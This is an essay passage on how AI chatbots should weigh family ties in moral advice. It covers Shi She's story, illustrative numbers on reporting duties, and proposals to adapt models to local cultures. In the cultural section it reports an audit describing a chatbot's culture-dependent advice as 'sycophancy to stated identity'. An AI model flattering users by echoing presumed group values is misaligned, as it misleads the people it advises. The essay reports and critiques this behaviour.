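A model can recommend reporting a brother and still treat the betrayal as a real loss. Huang retells an old Chinese story that shows how seriously a person can take a duty while breaking it. Shi She, the chief minister of the state of Chu, chased a murderer and discovered that it was his father. Shi let his father go and had himself locked up instead. He told the king that a son who isn't partial to his father isn't filial, and that a minister who doesn't keep the law isn't loyal. The king wanted to spare him, but Shi killed himself.

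Nobody should recommend Shi's solution, but he still thought the law mattered after he decided to break it. The bookkeeper can likewise decide to report her father without concluding that he no longer matters. She might tell him before telling the company, help him find a lawyer, and visit him if he goes to prison. A model that gave the relationship no weight would have no reason to suggest these steps.

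*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* includes an answer from o3-mini about a burglar who was a best friend. The answer refers to the friendship only as something that shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. A reader could agree with that verdict and still find the answer incomplete.

The weight of a duty can change without changing most verdicts. Suppose the reasons for reporting a fraud have a strength of 1 for $20, 3 for $200, 6 for $2,000 and 10 for $20,000. If the duty to a father has a strength of 2, the daughter should report everything except the $20 fraud. If its strength doubles to 4, only the verdict on the $200 fraud changes. Real reasons don't come with numbers like these, but the example shows why researchers would learn more about how much weight a model gives to family by testing it on small offences than on serious ones.

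Developers can easily train a model to say that reporting a brother will be painful, so sympathetic words are poor evidence that it gives the relationship any weight. The evidence would be better if the model's verdict on minor offences depended on how close the user is to the offender, or if that closeness changed what it suggests the user should do before and after reporting a serious offence.

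### Adapting advice to the user's culture

Varshney proposes that communities adapt models to their own values. Developers would release models openly, and each community would train a small set of extra numbers that changes a model's behaviour at low cost. A separate program would choose which set to use in a given situation. Varshney gives UlizaLlama as an example of what openness allows. Jacaranda Health made it for East Africa by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Swahili text and on local questions about health and farming.

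The clearest benefit of adapting advice to a person's circumstances is that it takes local facts into account. An adviser who doesn't know that a family will struggle to find paid care, or that a broken engagement will harm a younger sister's prospects, will give bad advice by the standards of almost any moral view. Adapting to such facts is less controversial than telling an eldest child in Lagos that she owes her parents more than an eldest child in Berlin does, when their situations are otherwise the same.

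Varshney's best reply is that a model without such adaptation isn't neutral, because somebody at a company chose its values and people in Lagos had no say.

But a person's country is a poor guide to what they value. All three chatbots in Jeripity Venkata's audit changed their advice when users named their country, and Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4's response as "sycophancy to stated identity". He acknowledges that the audit didn't measure what users in those countries want. The audit's claim about an outdated stereotype of Japan rests on faulty survey anchors, but stereotyping is a real risk even if that claim is set aside.

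People who ask for advice may also hold views that are unusual in their country. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of young adults in a country think parents should choose their children's spouses and 30% don't. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second ask a chatbot about an arranged match, the askers include 7% of all young adults who support the practice and 18% who oppose it, so 72% of the askers are opponents. A chatbot that adapted to the country's majority view would be wrong about most of the people it advised.

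People within the same culture also disagree about these conflicts. Eno notes that other old texts praise the son who testified about the sheep. According to Huang, Chinese scholars have been debating the passage again since the early 2000s. Liu Qingping called the Confucian view a source of corruption in Chinese society, Guo Qiyong defended it, and the Kant scholar Deng Xiaomang sided with Liu. Adapting a model to "Chinese values" would require choosing between these positions.

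Varshney acknowledges similar disputes among Hindus. Critics point to patriarchal texts such as the *Manusmṛti* and to the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. Varshney quotes the reply that people can now separate caste and gender from Hinduism and keep its more compassionate traditions. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle who would speak for a community when it trains its model. If the elders did, a young woman who wanted to refuse a marriage might be worse off with that model than with a foreign company's.

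A chatbot can avoid some of these problems by asking the user what she thinks she owes her parents instead of guessing from her country. It should probably defer to her answer more when she and her family bear the consequences than when outsiders do. For example, she is entitled to live by a belief that an eldest child must stay at home, but if she believes that a family's honour matters more than an assault, that doesn't reduce what she owes the victim.

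### Facts that would change the advice

If an adviser knew more about a particular case, much of the disagreement between Confucius and Euthyphro over it would disappear. A chatbot could ask about most of the following facts before recommending anything.

| Fact | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|
| The relative is still harming people | Reporting becomes more urgent, because private correction may take too long |
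| The relative has admitted the wrong and begun to repay | The case for dealing with it privately is stronger |
| The user has already confronted him and he refused to stop | The case for dealing with it privately is much weaker |
| An innocent person is under suspicion | Silence now harms somebody in particular |
| The relative abused or abandoned the user | On Jeske's view, the user owes him much less |
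| Nobody else can care for the parents | The eldest child has a stronger reason to stay or to arrange care before leaving |
| The user can't safely refuse the family's wishes | Her safety comes before any duty to respect those wishes |

Developers also need more general facts, because they have to set a model's default advice for users who say very little. Huang's defence of silence assumes that a father will listen to a loyal child and that punishment won't improve his character. If relatives who are only confronted privately usually offend again, the defence fails in most cases, however much a child owes a parent. But if most of them stop and make amends, a model that always recommends going to the authorities first gives worse advice than it could, even by an impartial standard.
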